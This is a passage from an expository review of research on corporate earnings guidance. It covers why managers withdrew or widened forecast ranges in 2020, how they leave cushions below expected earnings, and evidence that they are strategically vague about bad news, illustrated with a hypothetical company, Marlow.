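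The question covered every kind of guidance, including single figures, which have no range to widen. Managers were also recalling events from about a year earlier, and some who chose "cut" may also have widened the range without mentioning it. These limitations seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 44% and 6%.

One reason to withdraw guidance is that an honest range would have been nearly useless. Suppose Marlow's managers now expected $0.40 a share with a standard deviation of $0.60. A range with a 68% chance of containing the result would run from a loss of $0.20 to a profit of $1.00. Investors already knew that the year could be terrible or fairly normal, and many would have remembered only the possible loss.

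Even that range assumes the managers could estimate the standard deviation. In an ordinary year, they can estimate it from how far past results differed from their forecasts. In April 2020, they had no comparable year to use, and without an estimate of the likely error, they could not choose an honest width for the range.

The source of the uncertainty also mattered. A pandemic creates uncertainty about the whole economy, and guidance did not become more useful to investors under that kind of uncertainty. Marlow's managers knew their own mills and customers, but they had no special knowledge of when lockdowns would end. Investors therefore lost less from the managers' silence than they would have if the uncertainty had been about a single contract.

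Withdrawing guidance was also easier because so many other companies were doing it. A company that is the only one to withdraw guidance invites questions about what has gone wrong. One manager told Call and colleagues that the company considered stopping guidance when many others did, but instead simplified it and "made it a little wider".

A less innocent reason for withdrawing a forecast instead of widening it is that a company can miss even a very wide forecast. The survey does not show how many managers had this in mind. Fear of regulators is unlikely to explain much of the silence. In April 2020 the SEC's chairman publicly urged companies to keep giving forward-looking information and said he would not expect good-faith attempts to be second-guessed, though he could not promise that investors would be as forgiving.

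Most companies did not use the pandemic as an excuse to stop giving guidance permanently. In the same survey, 71% of managers said their overall guidance practice had not changed, 8% had suspended guidance temporarily, and 12% were giving less than before. If managers had mainly wanted to avoid being judged on their forecasts, more would probably have kept withholding guidance after conditions improved.

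Even outside the pandemic, managers may respond to uncertainty by withholding a forecast rather than widening its range. Bozanic and colleagues found that managers issue fewer numerical earnings forecasts when uncertainty is high. Studies that measure only the precision of published forecasts leave out managers who were too unsure to publish one, so they probably understate how much uncertainty affects what companies tell investors.

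## What a miss costs, and how managers protect themselves

Uncertainty explains some of the imprecision in guidance, but managers may also want to be vague when they know fairly well what their company will earn. If publicly falling short of their own forecast would hurt them, they could give a wide range that earnings are unlikely to fall below. They could also keep the range narrow and set it lower, which makes a shortfall less likely without making the forecast vaguer. Evidence that managers fear a miss therefore does not show that the fear makes them vague.

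### What managers expect after a shortfall

Call and colleagues asked managers at companies that forecast earnings what would happen if reported earnings fell below the bottom of their latest forecast range. About 123 answered.

| Consequence of a shortfall | Very likely (%) | Not at all likely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Later guidance is less credible | 70 | 3 |
| More scrutiny from analysts | 59 | 1 |
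| Significant fall in the share price | 56 | 3 |
| More scrutiny from the board | 41 | 11 |
| Pressure from hedge funds | 37 | 16 |
| Pressure from mutual funds | 24 | 23 |
| Campaign by activist shareholders | 11 | 37 |
| Lawsuit | 10 | 46 |
| Analysts stop covering the company | 5 | 66 |
| Shares become harder to trade | 2 | 52 |

The main harm managers expect from missing their guidance is a loss of credibility. One said that meeting guidance "is all about credibility and delivering on your promise to the markets". Others said that a miss can suggest that managers do not understand their own business. A company can lose credibility in this way only if it has made a forecast that can be checked.

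Even small misses seem to matter. "Headlines get written about disappointing earnings by a penny or two", another manager said. If a shortfall of one cent does nearly as much damage as a shortfall of five, managers have a strong reason to care exactly where the bottom of the range is.

Managers also put meeting their own guidance ahead of meeting other benchmarks. 79% called meeting their latest earnings guidance very important, compared with 62% for the analysts' consensus and 59% for earnings in the same quarter a year earlier. In an older survey, conducted by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal in 2003, managers ranked the year-earlier figure above the consensus, but the survey did not offer the company's own guidance as an answer. Call and colleagues warn that being surveyed about guidance may have nudged managers towards rating it as important.

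The penalty managers expect for a miss also varies by company. Managers at more profitable companies worried less about a falling share price, lost credibility and scrutiny from analysts and the board. Managers who gave guidance on more measures, such as sales and spending as well as earnings, seemed somewhat less worried about credibility, though the evidence for this is weak. They may think a miss on one figure does less damage when investors can see why it happened.

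### Share prices, jobs and pay

A company's share price usually falls when it earns less than investors expected, even if it had issued no forecast. The penalty for missing a forecast is only the extra fall. Suppose investors expect Marlow to earn about $1.00 a share and it earns $0.88. They will be disappointed whether Marlow had forecast $0.90 to $1.10 or nothing at all. The 56% of managers who expect a significant fall in the share price may be thinking of both the usual fall and the extra one.

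Some research tries to isolate the extra fall. Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker (2013), in *Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers’ expectations?*, cite studies which find that investors reward companies for meeting or beating the consensus and penalise them for missing it, even after controlling for news about the underlying business. The consensus is not the company's own forecast, but guidance helps to shape it. Managers also told Graham and colleagues that missing the consensus is worse once the company has given guidance, according to Quinto (2020), in *Are Critics Right About Quarterly Earnings Guidance?*

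Chief executives may lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Lee, Matsunaga and Park (2012), in *Management Forecast Accuracy and CEO Turnover*, found that chief executives of poorly performing companies were more likely to leave when their forecasts had been less accurate, whether earnings came in above or below the forecast. The link appeared mostly among less entrenched chief executives, whom the board could remove more easily. Lee and colleagues conclude that boards treat accurate forecasting as a sign of ability.

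That penalty would not necessarily encourage vagueness. If a board measures the error from the middle of the range, widening the range does not protect the chief executive. Setting the forecast low does not help much either, because unexpectedly good results also count against the chief executive. Disarray at the company could also explain the finding, since it could make earnings hard to forecast and give the board other reasons to replace the chief executive.

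Farrell and Whidbee (2003), in *Impact of firm performance expectations on CEO turnover and replacement*, found that boards deciding whether to replace a chief executive considered how far performance had deviated from expectations, as well as performance itself. Boards did this more when analysts agreed about the company's earnings or when many analysts followed it. Ziebart and Chi found that analysts disagree more after wide ranges, so a vague forecast might also protect a chief executive by leaving the board without a clear standard. However, no study cited here tests this full sequence of effects.

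Few chief executives are likely to think mainly about dismissal when they choose a range. *Long horizon institutional investors and the relation between missing quarterly analyst forecasts* notes that dismissal is an extreme punishment that boards seldom use and that appears to be only weakly linked to performance.

Bonuses change every year, so they could affect more managers. Hui and Matsunaga (2015), in *Are CEOs and CFOs Rewarded for Disclosure Quality?*, found that CEOs' and CFOs' bonuses tended to rise when their company's disclosure quality improved. The link was stronger at fast-growing companies, at companies with stronger governance, and for executives whose wealth depended less on the share price. But the study's quality index combines the accuracy of managers' forecasts with features of analysts' forecasts, so the result does not show what a missed forecast alone would cost an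 executive.

Several managers interviewed by Call and colleagues said that part of their employees' pay depended on performance against the guidance, and that unrealistic targets would be unfair to staff. This arrangement gives everyone involved a reason to want a lower target, but no obvious reason to want a wider range.

### How much lawsuits matter

Investors who lose money after a company misses its forecast may sue, claiming that the forecast misled them. According to Choi and colleagues, a 1994 study by Francis, Philbrick and Schipper traced 28 of the 45 lawsuits it examined to misleading earnings forecasts or early announcements about earnings. The study started with companies that investors had already sued, so it does not measure how likely a lawsuit is. It also predates the 1995 Act that made such suits harder to win.

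Managers who know that earnings will be bad also take a legal risk if they say nothing until the results come out, because investors can complain that the company withheld the news. A company worried about lawsuits may therefore issue a forecast, and Choi and colleagues suggest that it may keep the forecast imprecise so that investors have less to call inaccurate.

In the survey by Call and colleagues, only 9% of managers who give guidance were very much concerned that it would expose the company to shareholder lawsuits, and 36% were not concerned at all. But 47% of managers at companies that don't give guidance said they would be very much concerned.

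This gap could have several explanations. Fear of lawsuits may keep some companies from giving guidance, so the companies that do give it would be the less fearful ones. Managers who have never given guidance may also overestimate the danger. Their companies differ in other ways too, since they tend to be smaller and about half are in financial services. The 47% represents only about 28 people.

Managers at companies without guidance worried more about every consequence in the survey than managers who give guidance, so some of the difference may reflect general wariness. But the difference was unusually large for lawsuits, at 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with about 0.6 points for results that fall short of guidance.

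Lawsuits may influence guidance more than the 9% suggests. Managers may feel safe because they have already protected themselves by attaching legal warnings to their guidance and setting it low. Call and colleagues add that managers whose companies have never faced such a suit may underestimate the risk.

Call and colleagues grouped companies that issue guidance by their estimated risk of being sued. Managers at the riskier companies believed more strongly that guidance would increase that risk, but only 11% of them were very much concerned. Choi and colleagues report that more than 46% of managers in the survey by Graham and colleagues agreed that a company can avoid lawsuits by limiting its forward-looking disclosures. The two results are compatible, since a manager can believe that disclosing less prevents lawsuits without worrying much about being sued.

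In 1994 Douglas Skinner, who later co-authored the survey by Call and colleagues, suggested that managers avoid bad earnings surprises because of the cost of lawsuits and the damage to their reputation with analysts and investors. Much of the later research concentrated on lawsuits. In the survey, managers at companies that give guidance were seven times as likely to expect lost credibility after a shortfall as a lawsuit, which suggests that reputation is the greater concern for them.

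### Lowering the range instead of widening it

Suppose again that Marlow's managers expect earnings of $1.00 a share, with a standard deviation of $0.10. They are about to publish a range of $0.95 to $1.05, but they consider the 31% chance of a shortfall too risky. They could widen the range by five cents at each end or move the whole range down by five cents.

| Marlow's range | Width | Result below range | Result within range | Result above range |
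|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95 to $1.05 | 10 cents | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| $0.90 to $1.10 | 20 cents | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| $0.90 to $1.00 | 10 cents | 16% | 34% | 50% |

Both changes cut the chance of a shortfall from 31% to 16%, because that chance depends only on the bottom of the range. If managers will accept a shortfall with probability p, they should set the bottom at:

L = 1.00 + 0.10 × Φ⁻¹(p)

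Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a proportion p of the curve below it. It is negative when p is less than one half. For a 16% chance, it is about −1, which puts the bottom of the range at $0.90. The formula does not include the top of the range, so managers who fear only a shortfall can make the range as narrow as they like.

The cushion is the gap between what managers privately expect and the lower figure they publish. Measured from the midpoint of the range, the forecast in the third row has a cushion of five cents and the other two have none. The cushion raises the average distance between the midpoint and the result from about 8 cents to about 9, which makes the forecast slightly less accurate. The forecast is no less precise, and outsiders can still prove it wrong.

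Many managers say they leave a cushion. In the survey by Call and colleagues, 36% said their internal earnings projection was very likely to be in the upper half of their published range, and 24% said it was very likely to be above the range. Only 3% said it was very likely to be in the lower half, and 3% below the range. Call and colleagues add the 36% and the 24% and conclude that 60% of managers expect earnings above the midpoint. However, managers rated each position separately, so some may have been counted twice.

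Asked why a company might forecast conservatively, 46% of managers said that leaving room for an unexpected downturn completely explained it, and 25% said the same of wanting analysts to publish forecasts that the company could beat. Managers could again give both reasons a high rating. None gave a high rating to discouraging competitors.

The manager who budgets for $3.00 a share but first guides investors to $2.90 starts with a ten-cent cushion and has three cents left by the last quarter. A smaller cushion makes sense late in the year because less time remains for something to go wrong. But the manager plans to keep the last three cents to beat the company's forecast, not just to insure against bad luck.

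### Evidence of the cushion in published forecasts

A survey can only record what managers say, so Ciconte and colleagues looked for the cushion by comparing the ranges in quarterly earnings forecasts from 1996 to 2010 with the earnings companies later reported. Earnings came in above the top of the range about as often as below it (41.4% of forecasts against 42.4%), and exactly at the top for the other 16.2%. If managers centred their ranges on what they expected, earnings should have split about evenly around the midpoint instead.

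From 1996 to 2001, the typical result fell at the midpoint of the range. From 2002 to 2010, when most forecasts were ranges, it fell at the top. Ciconte and colleagues suggest that managers began using public ranges to lower analysts' forecasts because Regulation Fair Disclosure had stopped them from doing so privately. They also suggest that the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 made it riskier to reach a target by adjusting the accounts.

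Results above the midpoint could have other causes. Managers might adjust reported earnings upwards to beat the range, or they might be pessimistic by nature. Ciconte and colleagues therefore compared the first and last ranges a company issued for the same quarter. Reported earnings are the same for both ranges, and the researchers assume that a manager's temperament does not change within three months. In the earlier period, many results fell below the first range but above the last one. In the later period, results already tended to be above the midpoint of the first range, and even more so for the last range.

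This comparison also helps separate the cushion from uncertainty. Managers know more about the quarter when they issue the last range than when they issue the first, so honest uncertainty should have fallen. Yet the ranges became more pessimistic as the results approached, which is consistent with managers trying to set forecasts they can beat. Ciconte and colleagues also found more pessimism at large and fast-growing companies, which they thought would face more pressure to meet expectations.

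The companies in the survey by Call and colleagues have a similar record. Among companies whose managers were at least 70% confident in their ranges, about 55% of results fell above the range, 28% within it and 17% below it. To match those proportions on its bell curve, Marlow would publish a range of about $0.90 to $0.99, which is narrow and about five cents too low. If it published the widened range in the table, most results would instead fall inside the range.

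Not every set of forecasts contains a cushion. In Choi and colleagues' sample of annual forecasts, 54% were too high, counting ranges from their midpoint. Those forecasts cover 1995 to 2004, so many come from before the cushion became typical, and managers issued half of them more than 200 days before the end of the financial year. Hribar and colleagues found results evenly split between above and below the range, which also suggests that some forecasts have little or no cushion. Managers seem more likely to forecast low when the results are near and the pressure to beat the forecast is strongest.

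### Why the cushion works

Ciconte and colleagues found that analysts barely raise their own estimates to compensate for managers' low forecasts. From 2002 to 2010, analysts' estimates after a forecast stayed close to the midpoint of the manager's range, while the typical result was near the top. Analysts may find the midpoint convenient, or they may not want to upset managers whose cooperation they need.

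Investors adjusted more than analysts did. Their reaction on the day of a forecast was most consistent with their treating the top of the range as the managers' real expectation. Share prices clearly fell only when even the top of the range was below the existing consensus.

Marlow can therefore lower analysts' expectations with little effect on its share price. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and the company publishes a range of $0.90 to $1.00. The top of the range equals the consensus, so investors have little reason to sell, but analysts lower their estimates towards $0.95. When Marlow then earns the $1.00 it had expected all along, it beats the new consensus by five cents.

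Cushioning forecasts may also spread to managers who would prefer not to do it. If investors assume that every company's true expectation is near the top of its range, they will think Marlow expects $1.05 when it gives an honest range of $0.95 to $1.05. Earnings of $1.00 would then disappoint them. To convey what they expect, Marlow's managers have to lower their forecast as much as everyone else does.

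Quinto found further signs that companies that give guidance lower analysts' expectations. She studied 63,331 company-quarters from 2003 to 2015 and compared companies that gave quarterly guidance for at least 12 consecutive quarters with companies that gave none for as long. She reweighted the sample so that the two groups had similar sizes, profits and analyst coverage. Relative to the others, companies with guidance were more likely to meet the last consensus forecast before the results than the first one of the quarter. They were also more likely to narrowly meet the last consensus than to narrowly miss it.

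Companies can also reach a target by cutting research spending or managing their reported earnings. Quinto found no evidence that companies with guidance did either more than companies without it, and they appeared to cut research less. This makes lowered expectations a more plausible explanation for their success. However, her reweighting cannot remove differences she did not observe, and companies may choose to give guidance because their earnings are easier to steer towards a forecast.

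Managers also have reasons to limit the cushion. Choi and colleagues point out that an overly pessimistic forecast could push the share price down when the company issues it and up again when the results arrive, and that managers are still responsible if such a forecast misleads investors. Boards that punish large errors in either direction would also discourage a large cushion.

Managers need a larger cushion when earnings are more uncertain. In the year when Marlow may lose its largest customer and the standard deviation is $0.30, they have to lower the bottom of the range to $0.70 to keep the chance of a shortfall at 16%. If they also keep the range ten cents wide, they will publish $0.70 to $0.80 while expecting $1.00, and earnings will beat the range about three times in four. Investors would soon find such forecasts useless, so managers have more reason to widen the range.

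### Whether penalties make forecasts less precise

To show that penalties reduce precision, a study has to compare managers who are equally unsure but face different penalties, and few studies come close to doing this. Choi and colleagues found that forecast error was more strongly linked to the width of the forecast range when forecasts proved too high, and they suggest that fear of lawsuits explains the difference.

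But none of their tests measured how likely a company was to be sued or what a miss would cost it. The same pattern could appear if the businesses were unpredictable, or if the forecasts that earnings beat had been set low.

Forecasts became less precise after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. This fits a fear of penalties, because the Act may have made managers more worried about legal liability, though other changes in the same years could also explain it. But Choi and colleagues found no detectable change in the extra width of forecast ranges associated with shortfalls. If fear of lawsuits caused that extra width, one might expect it to have grown after the Act.

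Comparing countries comes closer to separating the effect of penalties from that of uncertainty, because laws vary for reasons largely unrelated to how well any one manager can forecast. Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2002) compared the forecasts of American companies with those of Canadian companies, which faced a lower risk of costly lawsuits. According to Choi and colleagues' summary of the study, the American forecasts were less precise, covered shorter periods and contained bad news more often.

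The American forecasts were less precise even though they were shorter-term, and shorter-term forecasts are usually more precise. This strengthens the case that penalties have an effect. However, more of the American forecasts were bad news, which could weaken the case because it may partly explain why they were vaguer. The two countries also differ in their industries and investors. Even so, this is the best evidence here that a higher legal penalty makes forecasts less precise.

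Another approach compares managers who have more or less to lose personally. *The Role of Executive Risk-Taking Incentives in Voluntary Disclosure Accuracy* (Baginski, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) looks at severance pay, which reduces what managers lose if they are fired, and at stock options that gain more from a rise in the share price than they lose from a fall. Managers with more of either gave more accurate forecasts. This suggests that managers reveal more of what they know when a mistake would hurt them less. However, the finding concerns accuracy rather than precision, and it would also appear if protected managers left smaller cushions in ranges of the same width.

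*Does Company Reputation Matter for Voluntary Disclosure Quality?* (2024) measured reputation using Fortune magazine's list of America's most admired companies and found that companies with better reputations were more likely to forecast earnings and did so more often. Some of them may be admired because their earnings are steady, which also makes forecasting safer. The result still counts against the simple idea that companies with good reputations avoid forecasting because they have more to lose from a miss.

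In the survey by Call and colleagues, 59% of managers at companies that give no guidance said they would be very much concerned about falling short of guidance, compared with 41% at companies that give it. The most worried managers, like the most unsure ones, may therefore give no guidance and so be missing from studies of its precision.

For companies that do publish forecasts, the evidence that managers build in a cushion is stronger than the evidence that penalties widen ranges. Managers describe the cushion themselves, and it shows up in thousands of results. Fear of penalties most plausibly leads to vagueness when lowering the target would not protect a manager. One such case is a penalty for landing outside the range in either direction. Marlow's chance of that is 62% with its original range and 66% with the lowered one, but only 32% with the widened one. Lowering the range also makes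 bad news look worse. If investors expect $1.20 and Marlow's managers expect $1.00, even an honest forecast without a cushion will hurt the share price.

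## Vagueness as a way to soften bad news

Suppose investors expect Marlow to earn $1.20 a share next year, while its managers expect $1.00 and are fairly sure of this to within ten cents. If they publish "$0.90 to $1.10", the share price will probably fall that day. They could instead publish "$0.80 to $1.20", or say only that they expect a difficult year. Both statements would be true but vaguer than what the managers know. Strategic vagueness means giving a less precise forecast than one's information allows, because of the effect on the audience.

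Managers with bad news have few alternatives to vagueness. If they stay silent, investors may later sue them for withholding the news, and if they publish a false figure, the audited results will show that it was wrong. A wide range that contains the true figure is much harder to fault. *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision*, a 2013 paper by Qiang Cheng, Ting Luo and Heng Yue, argues on similar grounds that managers may have more freedom over how precise a forecast is than over whether to issue one.

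Outsiders can almost never prove that a particular forecast was deliberately vague, because they would have to know what the managers knew that day. If Marlow forecasts "$0.80 to $1.20" and earns $1.00, its managers may have been sure of the figure to within ten cents or only to within twenty, and the result would be equally unsurprising in either case. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many forecasts, especially changes in precision when managers' motives change but their knowledge probably does not.

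### Why investors might not assume the worst

In theory, vagueness should not soften bad news if investors are certain that managers know what earnings will be. Suppose Marlow's managers know next year's earnings exactly, want a high share price and never publish a range that excludes the true figure. They publish "$0.80 to $1.20", and investors start by assuming the midpoint, $1.00. But managers who knew that earnings would be above $1.00 would have done better to publish the exact figure. So only managers who knew that earnings would be $1.00 or less would publish the range, and if every figure from $0.80 to $1.00 is equally likely, investors should expect $0.90. By the same reasoning, managers who knew that earnings would be $0.95 would also have published the exact figure. The estimate drops to $0.85, then to about $0.83, and ends at $0.80, where managers gain nothing by being vague.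 Economists call this process unravelling.

The argument fails when investors cannot tell what managers know. Some managers are unsure and have no exact figure to publish. If investors treated every vague forecast as the worst case, they would undervalue these managers' companies. Managers who do know the figure can therefore issue a vague forecast and be mistaken for those who don't.

Hughes and Pae (2004), in *Voluntary disclosure of precision information*, modelled an entrepreneur's choice of whether to reveal how precise an estimate is. According to the summary in *Managers' Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* (Cheng, Luo and Yue, 2010), an early draft of the 2013 paper, the entrepreneur reveals the precision only if it is high when the estimate is above what the market expected, and only if it is low when the estimate is below.

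The logic follows from how a sensible investor combines a new estimate with an old one:

new expectation = old expectation + w × (managers' estimate − old expectation)

w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation that measures how unsure investors were beforehand, and e is the standard deviation of the error in the managers' estimate. The more precise the estimate, the closer w is to 1 and the further investors move. If investors expected $1.20 and s is 20 cents, their new expectation will be:

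| Managers' estimate | If investors think e is 10 cents | If investors think e is 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $1.40 | $1.36 | $1.30 |
| $1.00 | $1.04 | $1.10 |

Precision raises investors' expectations by six cents when the news is good and lowers them by six cents when it is bad. So if Marlow's managers have bad news with an error of 10 cents, they would like investors to think the error is 20 cents. This can work even on investors who aren't naive. If investors see the vague forecast and think the managers are equally likely to be well informed or unsure, they will expect $1.07. Well-informed managers then gain three cents by being vague, which leaves managers who are honestly unsure worse off.

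Other models make different predictions. Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2008), in *Voluntary disclosures and information production by analysts*, added analysts who scrutinise what managers disclose. Managers in their model volunteer bad news only if it is sufficiently precise and disclose good news less accurately, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern in Hughes and Pae. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, modelled silence instead of vagueness, but doubt about what managers know matters there too. Shares can trade above the value of the company's expected cash flows when investors are unsure whether a manager is informed, but they trade below it when investors know the manager is informed and disclosure is costly.

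### Whether bad-news forecasts are less precise

A forecast is good news if it is above what investors or analysts expected and bad news if it is below. Early researchers collected their forecasts by hand, so their samples were small, and most found no clear link between bad news and precision. Baginski and Hassell found none in their 922 forecasts. According to Choi and colleagues, Bamber and Cheon (1998) found weak evidence that bad-news forecasts were less precise, but it lost statistical significance once they accounted for multiple forecasts from the same company. Skinner (1994) was the exception, studying 374 disclosures by 93 Nasdaq companies between 1981 and 1990 and finding that good-news disclosures were more precise than bad-news ones.

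In Choi and colleagues' much larger sample, 28.7% of numerical forecasts at or above the analysts' median were single figures, compared with 18.7% of those below it. After controlling for factors such as company size and the time left in the year, they found that the odds of a forecast being a single figure instead of a range were about half as high for bad news as for good news.

Part of that difference may come from counting forecasts that exactly matched the analysts' median as good news. These forecasts make up at least 5% of the sample. A manager who is only confirming the analysts' figure may naturally repeat it as a single number.

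Classifying the news by the share-price reaction almost eliminated the difference. Point forecasts made up 22.8% of good-news forecasts and 21.4% of bad-news ones, this time counting verbal and open-ended forecasts in the total. The price reaction is a noisier measure of the news, and it partly depends on how vague the forecast is. If a vague warning keeps the share price steady, this method may count it as good news.

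The size of the surprise had little effect on whether managers chose a point or a range, but larger surprises came with wider forecasts, particularly when the news was bad. The table below shows how much wider a forecast was than one that exactly matched the analysts' forecast, with the estimates converted into cents for a company with a $40 share price.

| Gap from analysts' median | Extra width, good news | Extra width, bad news |
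|---|---|---|
| 12 cents (the median gap) | 0.4 cents | 1.9 cents |
| 40 cents | 1.2 cents | 3.8 cents |
| $1.00 (about the average gap) | 3.1 cents | 7.8 cents |

For a typical surprise, bad news is associated with a forecast range only a cent or two wider. An investor looking at one company's forecast would not notice the difference.

In their 2010 draft, Cheng and colleagues reported a much larger difference. They sorted 7,466 quarterly forecasts by the size of the surprise. Among bad-news forecasts, the average width was equivalent to 13 cents around a forecast of $1.00 in the quartile with the smallest surprises and 41 cents in the quartile with the largest. For good-news forecasts, the average width stayed between about 11 and 15 cents and did not rise steadily with the surprise.

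But the draft measured width relative to forecast earnings, which exaggerates the pattern. If a company's forecast falls from $1.00 to $0.25, the measured width of a ten-cent range rises from 0.05 to 0.20, even though the managers have not widened the range. Choi and colleagues divided by the share price, which avoids most of this problem.

### Innocent explanations

Bad news may simply arrive when managers know less. If Marlow loses its largest customer, an honest range will be both lower and wider.

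Choi and colleagues tried to account for managers' uncertainty by controlling for the later forecast error, a rough measure of it. For a surprise of 40 cents, bad-news forecasts remained about 2.5 cents wider than good-news ones, almost the same as before. For a surprise of $1.00, the difference fell from 4.7 cents to 3.5. Uncertainty seems to explain some of the difference for large surprises, and it could explain more, since forecast error is a poor guide to how uncertain managers felt at the time.

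Timing could also make bad-news forecasts vaguer than good-news ones, even if every manager reported exactly what they knew. Managers who learn of a problem are under legal pressure to disclose it quickly, often before they know how large it is, but they can wait to announce good news until they are sure of the figure.

Choi and colleagues report that some chief financial officers surveyed by Graham and colleagues admitted they "do not mind 'fuzziness' in bad news disclosures". This shows that managers are sometimes deliberately vague, though not how often.

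### Forecasts before managers trade their own shares

The 2013 paper by Cheng, Luo and Yue uses a motive that changes from one forecast to the next. Managers often own shares in their company. Those about to sell want a high price, and those about to buy want a low one. If managers choose precision to suit themselves, it should change as follows:

| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders about to sell | More precise | Less precise |
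| Insiders about to buy | Less precise | More precise |

*Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* tests this on 10,799 earnings forecasts from 1999 to 2006. The researchers measured precision by the width of the range and compared forecasts issued before insider sales or purchases with other forecasts. Their controls included managers' uncertainty, the demand for information and the precision of the company's past forecasts. The results matched the predictions in all four cells.

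Uncertainty does not easily explain this pattern. If bad news were vague only because managers knew less, it should not become more precise when they are about to buy. Good news was more precise than usual before a sale, which would be unexpected if managers sold when they were unsure about the company's future and bought when they were confident.

Managers might also sell shares because a vague forecast has kept the price up, which would reverse cause and effect. The researchers report that neither this possibility nor differences in which companies issue forecasts explains their results.

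The effect was weaker when institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, owned more of the company. These investors tend to monitor managers more closely and demand clearer disclosure. The effect was stronger when investors had more difficulty judging how precise the managers' information was. This fits the theory, since managers can pretend to be unsure only if investors cannot tell.

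The effect also depended on the risk of being proved wrong. Narrowing a range to give good news more impact before a sale makes a miss more likely, while widening the range to soften bad news makes one less likely. The researchers found that trading motives had less influence on precision when managers would have had to narrow the range, which suggests that managers are more willing to be strategically vague than strategically precise.

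The 2010 draft makes the two "more precise" results look less secure. In it, Cheng and colleagues used fewer forecasts, all of them quarterly, and found no significant effect in either case. They did find the other two effects, though the one for good news before insider purchases was only marginally significant. Before insider sales, forecast ranges widened with the size of the bad news about three and a half times as fast as when no insider traded. The draft found a similar pattern before companies issued new shares, but only about 1% of the forecasts came before such an issue.

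The draft also casts doubt on the idea that fear of lawsuits explains why bad news is vaguer. If it did, ranges should widen faster as news worsens in industries where lawsuits are common than in those where they are less common. The rates were nearly the same. Most of the trading effects appeared only where lawsuits were less common, so legal risk may even restrain managers who want to be vague for their own profit.

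The dissertation *The timing of insider trading and management forecast credibility* found that executives issue more accurate and conservative forecasts before insider sales, and attributed this to fear of lawsuits. This is evidence against the idea that managers inflate forecasts before selling. The forecasts could still be vague, because a manager can give a range that is both low and wide.

### A natural experiment with short selling

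The best evidence that vagueness is deliberate comes from a change in short-selling rules that was unrelated to how much managers knew. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. American exchanges used to restrict short selling while a share's price was falling. From May 2005 to August 2007, the SEC suspended those restrictions for a pilot group of companies. It ranked the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad share index, by trading volume and picked every third one, so selection was close to random.

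Li and Zhang (2015), in *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior, and Management Forecast Precision*, compared the pilot companies with the rest of the index over the eight quarters before and the eight quarters after the change. They first checked whether the change affected share prices, and found that prices at the pilot companies reacted significantly more to bad-news forecasts afterward, while reactions at the other companies changed much less or not at all. Reactions to good news did not change in either group.

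Managers of the pilot companies then made their bad-news forecasts less precise. They had a new reason to soften bad news, and they probably knew it, because the SEC had published the list of companies months earlier and the press had covered the experiment widely. Being selected would not have made them less sure of their earnings than other managers.

Li and Zhang also found that the pilot companies' annual reports became harder to read when the news was bad. This extends the result to vague wording, which studies of point and range forecasts leave out. It also suggests that the share price was a motive, since the change made bad news lower the share price more but didn't alter the law on misleading forecasts.

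The experiment shows that managers became vaguer when bad news hurt the share price more, but not how much of the ordinary difference in precision between good-news and bad-news forecasts comes from the wish to soften bad news. The pressure may also have led some managers to stop issuing bad-news forecasts, in which case the forecasts before and after the change would come from somewhat different companies.

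### When managers use precision to impress

Managers can also give a more precise forecast than their information supports. In *Pseudo-precision?*, Hayward and Fitza argue that managers do this after a serious setback to convey authority and control over the company's performance. The paper finds that managers are more likely to do so when presenting brighter prospects.

This is consistent with the evidence that managers are vague about bad news, because the setback has already happened and the forecast concerns the recovery. Suppose a fire closes one of Marlow's mills, and its managers then forecast earnings of exactly $1.30 for the following year. The single figure suggests that they have the problem under control. If they expected a poor year, they would have reason to publish a wide range instead.

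Pseudo-precision also makes it harder to interpret the difference between good and bad news. Single figures make up 28.7% of good-news forecasts but only 18.7% of bad-news forecasts, so managers may be too vague about bad news, too precise about good news, or both. These percentages don't show which group's precision is closer to what managers know. The insider-trading evidence helps a little because it includes a comparison of both groups with forecasts that no insider trade followed. It suggests that managers depart from their usual practice in both directions.

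An experiment by Clarence Goh suggests why pseudo-precision might work. Participants judged the reliability of analysts' earnings forecasts. They trusted round-number forecasts less when uncertainty was high, but uncertainty made no difference to their trust in precise ones. Investors may be warier of forecasts from managers, who have more to gain than analysts from making a good impression.

### Whether investors and analysts see through it

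Baginski, Conrad and Hassell found that precise forecasts moved share prices more than vague ones in a sample of 868 forecasts issued between 1983 and 1986, but Pownall and colleagues did not find the same. In their 2010 draft, Cheng and colleagues found that investors reacted less to bad-news forecasts when they were vague, but that precision made no significant difference to their reaction to good news. If that is right, vagueness helps managers most when they have bad news.

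Investors should put less weight on an uncertain estimate, as the formula above shows, so a weaker reaction does not by itself mean that they were misled. They are making a mistake only if they are too generous, on average, to managers who give vague forecasts. In that case, share prices would tend to fall again after vague bad-news forecasts, once the results came out. Studies that measure only the reaction to the announcement cannot detect this later fall.

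Investors may be too generous. Ciconte and colleagues found that investors seem to treat the top of a range as what managers really expect, whereas unravelling would lead them to focus on the bottom. This makes sense if most managers set their ranges low, but it also rewards managers who widen a range. Marlow's honest range of $0.90 to $1.10 lies entirely below the consensus of $1.20. If its managers instead publish "$0.80 to $1.20", the top of the range reaches the consensus and the price may barely move.

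A wide range offers less protection from analysts, whose forecasts in the same study stayed close to the midpoint. Both of Marlow's ranges have a midpoint of $1.00, so analysts would probably cut their forecasts by about the same amount with either range. To avoid that, the managers would have to raise the midpoint, which would be misleading, or give a verbal forecast, which has no midpoint. However, Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Libby, Tan and Hunton (2006), on whether the form of guidance affects analysts' forecasts, to support the view that precise forecasts can have more impact.

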